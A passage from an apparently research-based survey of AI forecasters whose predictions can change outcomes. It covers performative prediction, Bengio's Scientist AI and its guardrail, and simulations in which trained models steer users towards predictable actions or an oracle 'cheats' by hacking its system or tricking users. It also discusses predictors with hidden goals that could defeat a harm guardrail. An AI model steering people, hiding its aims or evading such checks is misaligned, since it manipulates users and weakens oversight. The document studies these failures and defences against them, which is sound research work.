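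Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider this kind of forecaster safer than one that optimises its influence, because its reports are honest and it doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. They would still prefer a forecaster that predicts only things it can't influence, since a fixed point reached by accident can be as harmful as one reached on purpose.

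Ordinary training can also make people more predictable without rewarding the model for doing so. Suppose a manager reviews the budget on 60% of mornings, and a forecaster trained on past mornings says 60%. The manager then starts reading the forecasts. On half of all mornings, he does whatever the forecast says is more likely, so reviews now happen on 80% of mornings. After retraining, the forecaster correctly says 80%, and its expected penalty has fallen from 0.24 to 0.16 because the manager is easier to predict, even though the training program never compared his old and new habits.

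The choice of comparison matters in other training methods too. Some methods minimise *regret*, the gap between the forecaster's score and the score of the best available rival. Oesterheld and colleagues score the rival on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own reports. They prove that, under certain continuity conditions, average regret goes to zero if and only if average error does. If developers instead scored the rival on the outcomes its own reports would have caused, the forecaster could keep its regret low only by steering outcomes as well as the best rival does.

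A prediction market can weaken steering by dividing influence among many traders. Suppose the price is the average of 100 traders' reports, each trader receives a squared penalty, and the price affects the project with a slope of 0.3. Each trader's report then affects the project with a slope of 0.003, and the price settles at about 70.1% instead of 85%. This protection depends on the traders acting separately.

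### Four ways steering could return

Hudson lists four ways steering could arise even if ordinary training ignores a forecaster's influence and developers never deliberately train for steering.

The model might itself search among several possible reports, estimating the score each would earn and choosing the best. Developers might build in such a search, or the model might learn it because it helps with hard questions. On historical questions, the search would always select the honest report. If the model had information showing that people would read its report, the same search would select 85% for the project, with no further training.

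Developers or customers might also select among finished models. Suppose a company tries two forecasters on separate but similar projects and keeps the one with the better record. The forecaster that reports 85% has an expected penalty of 0.2010, while the honest one has 0.2100. Luck would hide this difference in a short trial, since the standard error of the difference falls to 0.009 only after about 1,600 projects each, but a service that scores thousands of published forecasts a day could detect it. Even if each model's training program ignored influence completely, the market would favour the model that steers outcomes. Researchers have tested a version of this selection, called population-based training, in simulations with small models.

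Hudson's third route is generalisation. A model trained only on history might behave differently once it learns that its forecasts can change events.

The last route is training without gradient updates, such as an evolutionary method that keeps the best-scoring models and varies them. Oesterheld and colleagues add that some gradient methods have the same effect. In policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, the model tries different reports and the training program reinforces those that score higher. If the model tries 70% and 85% on many projects whose managers read the reports, it will learn to favour 85%. On projects that have already finished, the same method rewards honesty, because no report can change the result. The effect of training therefore depends on whether the scored reports could have influenced their outcomes, as well as on the training method.

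### Different predictors that fit the same history

The generalisation route is the hardest to rule out by inspecting the training procedure. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that historical data contain no examples of an oracle's prediction affecting its outcome. Models that would treat their own influence quite differently can therefore have identical training records.

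Suppose the project has a 64% chance of success if nobody hears a forecast, and its chance responds to a forecast people do hear in the same way as before. Four forecasters that gave the same answers in training could now each give a different one.

| What the forecaster learned to do | Its report | True chance after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what happens if nobody hears a forecast | 64% | 68.2% |
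| Predict what happens if people hear a simpler forecaster that says 64% | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Predict what happens once people hear its own report | 70% | 70% |
| Give the report with the best expected score | 85% | 74.5% |

Whether the report of 64% is honest depends on why the forecaster gives it. If the forecaster doesn't realise that anyone will read its report, it believes 64% and is honestly mistaken. If it knows that it has readers, it is answering a different question from the one the company asked. Rubi and Johannes think it would be safer for the forecaster not to know about its influence, because it would then have no reason to use that influence. But it is hard to remove one fact from a model reliably, and trying could make its other predictions worse. A model might also work out that it has readers just from knowing that machines can make predictions.

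Forecasters may also differ in whether their goals extend to future questions. A *myopic* forecaster's goal covers only the current question. A forecaster whose goal is to maximise its total accuracy over time would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one whose goal is to minimise its total error would do best with no more questions. Training on old records would not reveal these differences, because no answer can change which question comes next.

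A forecaster could also care about having been right. If an AI agent with this motive predicts that a project will fail and is later assigned to work on it, the agent could make the project fail. During training it had no chance to act between the forecast and the outcome, so its training record would look the same as that of an agent without this motive.

Rubi and Johannes argue that honest reporting is a simpler procedure than maximising a score. Both require an estimate of the probability of success, but maximising the score also requires working out which report would score best. On historical questions this extra step never changes the answer, so if training favours simpler procedures, it should favour honest reporting. The argument is weaker for a model that has already learned to search and plan for other tasks, because the extra step may then add little complexity. It also doesn't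 establish whether the model will answer 64% or 70%, since both can be direct reports of an estimate.

One commenter on the post thinks oracles would obviously be myopic by default. A respondent agrees that myopia is more likely than not, but says that nothing in training pushes towards it and that researchers had no way to guarantee or test for it. Another commenter warns that later training on human approval could remove the myopia. Rubi and Johannes think complete blindness to consequences is unlikely to arise by default.

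In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a similar range of possibilities for language models. A model that predicts text well might be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent maximising its long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent seeking power. They write that if people know only that a model was trained to predict, "there is nothing we can safely do with it", because it could do anything in unfamiliar situations. They are still hopeful about predictors because they think accurate prediction is a simple enough goal to be easier to instil than most others.

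They also describe a danger that doesn't require the predictor to have any goals. If someone asked a model to predict a document from a future in which AI systems write most documents, an accurate predictor would write what such a system would write, including any attempt to manipulate the reader. The predictor would be honest about what it expects, but its user would still be reading manipulative text.

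Hudson and Treutlein contributed to nearly all the work described so far, so its agreement should count as one line of argument, not several independent ones. We can't tell from this argument how often training produces each kind of forecaster. That is an empirical question, and it is harder to test because a model may be able to tell a test question from a live one.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to design training to rule out some of these possibilities. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". His proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world. In the safety argument that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026, the predictor's target is the *posterior*, the set of probabilities that Bayes' rule gives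 from broad prior assumptions and a fixed collection of data.

#### Separating facts from claims

Ordinary language models learn to predict what people write, including exaggeration, flattery and lies. In the Scientist AI design, each training record must be labelled either as a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or as a record that a particular source made a claim. Bengio and colleagues call this *contextualisation*.

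Suppose a project lead writes that a project is on schedule. The data would record that the lead wrote this and when, and the predictor would also have to estimate whether the project was on schedule. A user could then ask about the project itself instead of what a project lead would say. If the predictor learned from other evidence that project leads are usually too optimistic, it could give the claim little weight.

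This depends on the predictor giving factual statements their intended meaning, even in areas where it has seen almost nothing but claims. Bengio and colleagues expect this because one fact can explain many people's statements, which is simpler than explaining each statement separately, but they list it as an assumption to be tested. They also say what contextualisation must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it, so nobody could build the system from the paper alone.

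#### Keeping consequences out of training

The second part is consequence-invariant training. Under its basic rule, developers must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its released answers cause, or what anyone predicts or wants them to cause. This forbids reinforcement learning from real-world results. It would also close the selection route, because it forbids choosing between saved versions of a model by how accurate they were after release.

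Developers may still record what happens after a release and use it to train a later predictor. In the budget example, the next round of training data could then include the manager's new habit. But if the data also records which forecast the manager read, the next predictor could learn how forecasts affect the manager instead of treating 80% as a natural habit.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If we swap future events that the prior assumptions treat as equivalent and leave the past unchanged, training should treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike, so it should not favor one of these futures over another. They prove that the posterior has this symmetry.

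They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right at random along a line, with odds that depend partly on the published forecast. If left and right are mirror images, a predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the marker from every position towards a point ten steps right of the centre, because any pull towards that point must be matched by an equal pull towards the point ten steps left. The mirror symmetry does allow the predictor to pull the marker towards the centre, which is its own mirror image. On its own, it also allows the predictor to push the marker outwards on both sides, which would make the marker's movements easier to predict. Ruling that out requires further symmetries or the basic rule against rewarding consequences.

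Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry is hard to check from a system's behaviour. They leave its exact relationship to the basic rule for future work.

#### Treating a forecast as an action

Scientist AI can be aware of its influence. Its designers treat releasing a forecast as an *intervention*, whose effects the predictor can estimate as it would those of any other action. For the project, it would estimate a 64% chance of success if the company releases nothing, 70% if it releases a forecast of 70%, and 74.5% if it releases one of 85%. The training program must not use these estimated effects to adjust the predictor towards a preferred result.

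A separate program, the *scaffold*, then selects the forecast to release. It searches for a fixed point, which is 70% here. If there are several, it chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit. For the bank, the rule might be to pick the forecast with the lowest chance of a run, so the scaffold would release 10%. If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can release the forecast that comes closest to being one.

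The system therefore has a preference about outcomes again, but the preference is in a program that people can read. As with Heitzig's sets, the company can check the predictor's estimate only for the forecast it releases. Bengio and colleagues propose training the predictor on small artificial examples in which forecasts affect outcomes. They also assume that the causes at work in past events will govern future ones. If people react to the predictor in ways that resemble neither the examples nor past events, its estimates could be wrong without anyone noticing.

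This approach addresses generalisation more directly than historical training does, because the predictor was trained to estimate its own influence. The predictor could still have learned to search for reports that serve some hidden purpose, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues address with an argument about probability.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the chance of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. A predictor could defeat this check by underestimating the increase. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers would raise the chance of the harm above a chosen limit, according to the ideal posterior.

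Their main theorem states that, at every stage of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far each predictor is from the posterior. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors that the random settings at the start of training give in any band. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training could multiply the dangerous share within a band.

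The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most *C*_bad times the share at the start, and that starting share is at most *R*_shell. The share after training is therefore at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell in every band, and so is the average over all bands. If *R*_shell were one in a billion and *C*_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C*_bad were also a billion, the bound would be 100%, which is uninformative.

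Given the theorem, the question becomes how large the two factors are. The theorem formally requires only that *C*_bad be finite. Bengio and colleagues argue separately, and less formally, that both factors are small.

#### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument that *R*_shell is small relies on the harm requiring many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 important messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) made an earlier form of the argument, that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

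The independence assumption makes an enormous difference, and Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't use it. A neural network applies the same internal settings to every conversation. If a single misunderstanding caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors had it, then 1% of predictors would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues recognise this weakness more generally in the paper's appendix, where they say that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the necessary errors lie in directions where the model can change a great deal with little effect on its training loss.

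#### Does training make them more common?

The argument that *C*_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training. Because such training doesn't reward causing harm, it could favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature that it does favour. This is a reasonable argument against deliberate selection, but it doesn't limit how strong an accidental association could be. For example, training might favour a general ability to plan because it improves predictions, and predictors that plan might be dangerous more often than others.

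Nobody can yet calculate either factor directly. Sampling random starting points wouldn't help much, because the bands that matter contain good predictors, and a network with random settings almost never predicts well. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would disprove the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would be weaker evidence, since the search might have missed them.

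The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt the argument about *C*_bad. The predictor should approach the posterior with enough computing power, so a system that would be safe with the posterior should eventually be safe with the predictor. This assumes that training converges and that the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. The second assumption could fail because the guardrail checks answers one at a time, and many small risks that each pass could add up to a large one.

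### Objections and replies

LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, calls the framework "a fundamental shift" in the development of safe AI in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper's own claims are narrower, covering only dangers that arise from the predictor's own hidden goals. They exclude misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and data that someone selected to steer the result. The paper also leaves open what happens when several predictors interact, and such interaction can defeat the counterfactual oracle's protection.

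A predictor might also hold information that it doesn't reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system must explain its answers through explicit statements and assign a probability to each. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would conflict with these probabilities, and training would penalise the conflict. They accept that this is only a partial solution, because a network could hold information that never appears in its statements. For that case they rely instead on the argument that harmful patterns of error are rare.

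*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the approach would have the same alignment failures as AI agents and would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design avoids this problem by including the predictor's released answers in the world it models.

The same predictor could also become part of an agent if its scaffold used the predictions to choose actions. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, Bengio believes this can be done without losing the safety guarantees. The 2026 paper doesn't cover the safety of such agents, so its theorem doesn't support that belief.

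Wiblin also reports critics' concern that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio answers that the new design need not cost more and that developers could build it in stages. The paper's guarantees, however, apply to a predictor that doesn't start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment in which developers adapt an existing model and test whether it becomes more honest, but that model would keep whatever it had already learned from imitating people.

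## Simulations with small models

The proofs and arguments so far don't show how much steering a given incentive would produce in practice, so several researchers have built such incentives into small artificial worlds. The researchers chose the rules of those worlds, including how strongly a forecast influences events. So their results can show that a mechanism operates when its conditions hold, but not how often large models meet those conditions.

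### The best report in random worlds

The theorems limit how far the best-scoring report can be from the truth, but they don't give its typical distance. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the typical distance by generating 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. For every outcome, they drew a random set of probabilities describing what would happen if the forecaster announced that this outcome was certain. If a forecast was spread over several outcomes, the resulting probabilities were the average of those sets, weighted by the forecast. A program then searched for the report with the best expected score under the squared penalty. It didn't finish within two minutes in 52 worlds, which left 948.

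The mean straight-line distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100. A forecaster would be off by about that much if it overstated one outcome by seven percentage points and understated another by seven. The distance was below 0.042 in a quarter of the worlds, below 0.076 in half, and above 0.138 in a quarter. The best report was further from the fixed point, by 0.152 on average, because announcing it also changed the true probabilities.

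These errors are large, but the forecaster also had a lot of influence. The published averages imply that, in a typical world, changing the report could move the true probabilities by up to 0.56 times the size of the change. A line fitted to the results gives a gap of about 0.04 where this ratio is 0.3 and about 0.16 where it is 0.8. But influence explains only about a tenth of the variation between worlds. The position of the fixed point had a stronger but less consistent effect.

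The theoretical limit based on influence alone was much too high, exceeding the actual gap by 0.40 on average. A version that also accounts for how far the report is from an even spread over the outcomes exceeded the gap by only 0.06. A user can calculate this version only after receiving the report, but can still use it to decide how much to trust the report.

With two outcomes, the largest possible misreport grows with the influence slope until it reaches 25 percentage points at a slope of 0.5. At a slope of 0.8 it is only 10 points, because an extreme forecast moves the true chance close to the forecast value. If the project's fixed point were just above 50% at that slope, the best report would be 100%, and the true chance would rise to about 90%.

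The program in this study calculated the best reports directly instead of training a model to find them, so the figures measure the incentive to misreport, not how a trained model would respond to it.

### Training a model to steer, and training it to stop

Hudson trained models in experiments released in December 2024. Each round of the simulation has eight variables describing the situation, eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A neural network with random settings determines how likely each outcome is after each action. The model being trained forecasts the outcomes of all eight actions, and a simulated user then picks one, usually an action whose forecast looks good given the user's preferences.

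Ordinary training would ignore the model's influence on that choice. Hudson deliberately included it, so that the training program calculated how each change in a forecast would affect both its score and the user's choice. If *π*₁ is the chance that the user takes action 1 and *s*₁ is the expected logarithmic score of the forecast for it, training tries to increase

*π*₁*s*₁ + *π*₂*s*₂ + … + *π*₈*s*₈.

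The model can do this by improving its forecasts or by steering the user towards actions that are easy to predict.

Models trained this way became the most accurate about the actions the user took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the user's results stopped improving. Hudson attributes the fall to a feedback loop. If the model forecasts an action poorly, it loses points whenever the user takes that action. Training then pushes the model to steer the user away from the action, and may discourage a more accurate forecast if it would make the user more likely to take the action.

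Hudson compared the ordinary score with the zero-sum score, under which a model gains only by forecasting better than a rival. In one version, the rival is a frozen copy of the model that makes identical forecasts, so the model can gain by improving a forecast but not by steering the user. In the other, two slightly different forecasts from the same model compete. The program produces them by randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique called dropout. Under both versions, accuracy improved across all the actions, and the user's results kept improving past the point where they levelled off under the ordinary score. Both differences were statistically significant.

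Hudson then tested three ways to remove steering from models that had already learned it: the two zero-sum scores, and ordinary training that left out the model's influence on the user's choice, much as training on historical data does. All three reduced steering. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as leaving out the influence, because the two methods adjust the model in almost the same way. The dropout version worked faster and reduced steering further than either, but only its advantage over leaving out the influence was statistically significant.

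Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate of two forecasts gains if the user takes the action they disagree about. Training would then reward forecasts that bring neglected actions back into use. The experiment didn't test the harder case in which one forecaster has more information than the other, because both forecasts came from one network and differed only by chance.

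The results changed little when Hudson used the squared penalty, added more rivals or started with models already trained on historical data. The last result suggests that starting with an honest model offers little protection if later training rewards influence. The training program rewarded steering directly, so the experiments don't show that it would appear without such a reward.

### Steering that comes from selection

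Developers might also produce steering by accident if they keep whichever models score best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) using population-based training, in which several learners train side by side. At regular intervals, a program replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to the training settings. Each learner's own training optimizes only its current score.

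In the forecasting test, a learner predicts two numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step instead of varying at random. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the learner's expected squared error on the current step, but makes the first number easier to predict on the next. Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never did this, but those trained with population-based training often did, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

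Another test has the same trade-off but doesn't involve forecasting. A learner repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raises its reward on the current step by half a point and lowers its reward on the next by a full point, so a learner trained only on its current reward should defect. Learners did so when they trained without selection, but they often cooperated in large populations with frequent copying.

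Cooperation appeared even when the program selected after every step, which counts against the explanation that selection takes in a longer period than each learner's own training does. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too. Cooperators therefore tend to be in a better position, which gives them higher current scores even though cooperating lowers those scores, and the program selects them for it.

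This kind of correlation can also mislead a learner that faces no selection. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. It did so only when the researchers gave it a particular starting position and one artificial memory, and it always defected without them.

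As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the world, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited whichever learner came next. In both tests, this reduced steering to nearly the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Rotation should help only if a forecast makes later questions easier. In the project example, the forecast influences the event used to score it, so the forecaster would benefit before it moved on.

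Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicts which article a visitor will click, and the site puts that article at the top. Seeing an article makes that type of visitor more interested in similar ones, and visitors who like what they see come back more often. Under these rules, the audience changes however the network is trained. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, selection improved the predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site.

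A more accurate network might change its audience more whether or not it was trained with selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks of equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, networks trained with selection changed the audience less than those trained without it, and above 60% they changed it more. This suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive. Rotation didn't help on the news site, possibly because the copies had developed different audiences that needed different predictions.

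Large language models would be exposed to this kind of selection if their developers used population-based training. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, report that the method "has seen little use" in the later stages of training. They tried it on groups of eight models with 4 or 9 billion parameters. On reasoning problems and simulated assistant and coding tasks, the groups did better than eight models trained separately with the same computing power. This result may encourage other developers to adopt the method. The tasks came from fixed sets, so a model had little opportunity to make later ones easier, but it would have that opportunity if a developer selected models by their record on published forecasts.

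### Four oracles in one world

In 2019 Armstrong compared four oracle designs in one artificial world. The oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5, people react to the prediction, and the oracle's loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Two predictions, −2 and 4, are correct on average once people have heard them. Outcomes vary much more after a prediction of 4, so its expected loss is 16, compared with 1 for −2. A prediction of −2.5 has an even lower expected loss, 0.25, although the average outcome after it is −3. Armstrong also set the loss for a prediction of 2.5 to zero, to represent an oracle that cheats by hacking the system or tricking its users.

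| Design | Prediction it settles on | Average outcome after people read it | Expected loss when read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 4 or −8 | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth, whole numbers only | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | −2 or −4 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth, steps of 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0, by cheating |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The oracle that ignores its influence predicts the average of all the outcomes it has seen. In most of the 1,000 runs it settled on 4, which is honest but has a far higher loss than −2, the other honest prediction. In the rest it fell to the lowest number allowed. It never settled on −2 because, near −2, the average outcome moves by two for every change of one in the prediction. An oracle that starts slightly below −2 therefore moves lower with each update.

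Recent theory offers a way to deal with such strong influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that a large enough penalty on the size of predictions makes retraining settle down, provided that outcomes also depend on something other than the prediction. The penalised predictions are no longer honest, but if people's response follows a straight line, developers can work out the honest one from two rounds of retraining. In Armstrong's world, an oracle that starts at −2.5 and retrains fully, without a penalty, would next predict −3 and then −4. The second change is twice the first, so the slope is 2, and the honest prediction is

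(−3 − 2 × (−2.5)) / (1 − 2) = −2.

This calculation can't help if there is no fixed point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such a case, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although the best-scoring prediction is ½.

The low-bandwidth oracle takes its influence into account but can answer only in whole numbers. It tries each number many times, then keeps the one with the lowest average loss. It chose the honest −2 about as often as −3, which is off by one, because their expected losses are equal. The high-bandwidth oracle works the same way but has 101 possible answers. It found the cheating answer and gave it from then on. The low-bandwidth oracle didn't cheat only because Armstrong had not made the cheating answer a whole number. Armstrong also built that answer into the simulation, so the result doesn't indicate how common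 such answers would be for a real oracle.

The counterfactual oracle learned only from the one round in ten in which its prediction was erased and replaced with a zero. It soon settled on 1, the average outcome when people see a zero, rather than the cheating answer. When people read its prediction, it was less accurate than the low-bandwidth oracle's but much more accurate than that of the oracle that ignores its influence.

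## Training signals that remain when a forecast changes nothing

Developers can still use a forecast to train the forecaster when nobody acts on it. They can compare it with the outcome of an event that has already happened, wait for an outcome that nobody knows yet, or compare it with other forecasts. Some of these comparisons reward a forecaster for reporting what it believes, some only for being right, and some for agreeing with somebody else.

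### Questions whose answers developers already know

A language model's training text ends on some date, so the model has to forecast later events even if its developers already know how they turned out. Developers can therefore ask about thousands of these events and score the answers immediately. Because the events have already happened, the training can't reward the model for influencing them.

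Recent projects mostly use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use a version of it in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

1. The training program picks a resolved question and gives the model summaries of news published before a cutoff date.
2. The model makes eight separate attempts, each with its own reasoning and a final probability.
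3. The program scores each attempt against the recorded outcome, using a strictly proper rule.
4. It subtracts the average score of the eight attempts from each score.
5. It adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the project question and reports 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Under the squared penalty, the scores after subtraction are as follows.

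| Report | If the project succeeded | If it failed | Average if 70% of such projects succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.1225 | +0.2275 | −0.0175 |
| 60% | −0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 |
| 70% | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 |
| 90% | +0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 |

Training favours the report of 90% after a success and the report of 50% after a failure. It favours the report of 70% only when results are combined over many similar questions, so this kind of training needs a lot of them.

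Subtracting the group's average score leaves the best report unchanged, but the standard method also divides by the spread of the group's scores. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this division can move the target away from the honest report. In the table, the scores are more than twice as spread out after a failure as after a success, so dividing by the spread gives each success more than twice the weight of each failure. If the model gave only the table's four reports, each equally often, training would aim for about 85% instead of the honest 70%, even though the scoring rule would still be strictly proper.

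Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model. With the division, its probabilities got steadily worse during training, whether they rewarded it with the squared or the logarithmic score. It picked the right outcome about as often as before, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed that its probabilities had become too extreme.

### How the choice of reward changes the forecaster

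In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. Most have open-ended answers, such as the name of a country's next prime minister. The model gives an answer and the probability *q* that it is right. It scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong, so an honest model's expected score is *q*².

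They compared three rewards. One depended only on whether the answer was correct, so the stated probability had no effect on it. Under this reward, the model's probabilities were poor, and its average score was below zero, lower than if it had stated 0% every time.

The second reward was the score itself. It improved both the answers and the probabilities, but in about 40% of samples the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero. That probability was honest, since "Unknown" is almost never the correct answer. But the model had little incentive to guess, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of only 0.01, compared with zero for "Unknown".

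The third reward added one point for a correct answer, which made the same guess worth 0.11. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples. The model gave more correct answers, and its probabilities scored at least as well as before. The bonus doesn't depend on *q*, so the model still scores best by stating its honest probability for any given answer.

Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper scoring rules by training the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with each. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions for training and 965 others for testing. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower values are better in both columns.

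| Training score | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Squared (Brier) | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| No forecasting training | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

For comparison, always reporting 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have a squared error of 0.204.

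The same report is best under all five rules, but limited training brought the models closer to it under some rules than others. Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because its penalties are so uneven. If an event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 45% to 55% adds five times as much squared penalty as raising it from 5% to 15%. Under Beta(8,8), it adds about 1,900 times as much. Most of the events didn't happen, so many forecasts belonged in the low range, where this rule penalizes good and poor reports almost equally. Oesterheld and colleagues expected this weakness in their exponential rule, whose penalties are also very uneven.

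The comparison is limited because Turtel and colleagues trained each model once. The models also used different amounts of computing, since the wordiest wrote about seven times as much text as the tersest. When they trained the squared and logarithmic versions three times each, small differences in overall score varied from run to run, but the two versions still differed in the kind of error they made. The squared-score model drew more useful information from the evidence, while the logarithmic-score model's forecasts varied less at random. The logarithmic-score model may therefore suit a company that acts on single forecasts, and the squared-score model may suit one that can average several.

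### Rewarding the search for evidence

In these experiments, other programs gathered the news, so the reward depended only on how well the model interpreted it. McCarthy also wanted the weatherman's payment to encourage useful experiments. AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues' system, comes closer to this because the model itself searches an archive of dated news, reads articles and runs calculations before reporting a probability for each possible outcome. It forecasts the same event on several dates, and the program scores each forecast against the final outcome.

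Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air in this way on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. On 230 later events, its squared error, summed over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771. The model's most likely outcome was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. A version trained on only one date per event had a squared error of 0.668.

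Several models made forecasts from two saved sets of articles, one that the model had found before training and one that it had found after. Their errors were 0.011 to 0.016 lower with the articles found after training. When the trained and untrained models used the same articles, the trained model's error was about 0.06 lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, and a smaller part came from better searching.

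They also trained GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak and colleagues' method, which gives the model the evidence. When the trained model had to search for evidence itself, it used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training, and its error rose slightly to 0.765. Rewarding a model for interpreting evidence it is given doesn't necessarily teach it to look for more.

AlphaBet rewards each forecast only for its own score. One version let the model keep a notebook between dates but gave no extra reward for notes that helped with later forecasts. This version did slightly worse than the one without a notebook. Scoring each date separately may waste some useful learning, but it also means the model gets no reward for making a later question easier.

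### When the model already has the answer

Training on past events works only if the model doesn't know what happened. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways the answer can leak. In feature leakage, the material the model receives contains information from after the forecast date. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome from its training text.

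Search engines are a common source of feature leakage. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020. The top results were about American politics, although that date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. One page had the wrong date, and the search engine had probably ranked another page highly because of what happened later. Parametric leakage is harder to rule out because developers' published cutoff dates are only approximate. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a summit held that month, though it may have guessed.

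A model can also infer an answer from the fact that someone is asking. Suppose a developer in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was no. Paleka and colleagues found that answers could be inferred in a similar way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another.

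A model that has seen the outcome and reports 99% is honest, but it is remembering instead of forecasting. Training then rewards confidence that it can't justify on new questions. In Chandak and colleagues' first batch, more than 40% of the questions that passed an initial check contained the answer in their wording. A model trained on unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, while one trained after the researchers removed the leaks got better. They also replaced live search with a fixed news archive and used only articles published at least a month before each outcome. Ye and colleagues trained only on forecasts dated after the release of the model they started from, so its original training text couldn't contain the outcomes.

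### Questions about tomorrow

The surest protection against leakage is to ask questions before anyone knows the answers. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this every day. It collects possible events from 72 websites and selects about 500 questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. At 20:00 the model searches the web and makes four attempts at each question, and the system stores them. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the squared penalties and updates the model. Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days, and the models' accuracy, squared error and calibration all generally improved.

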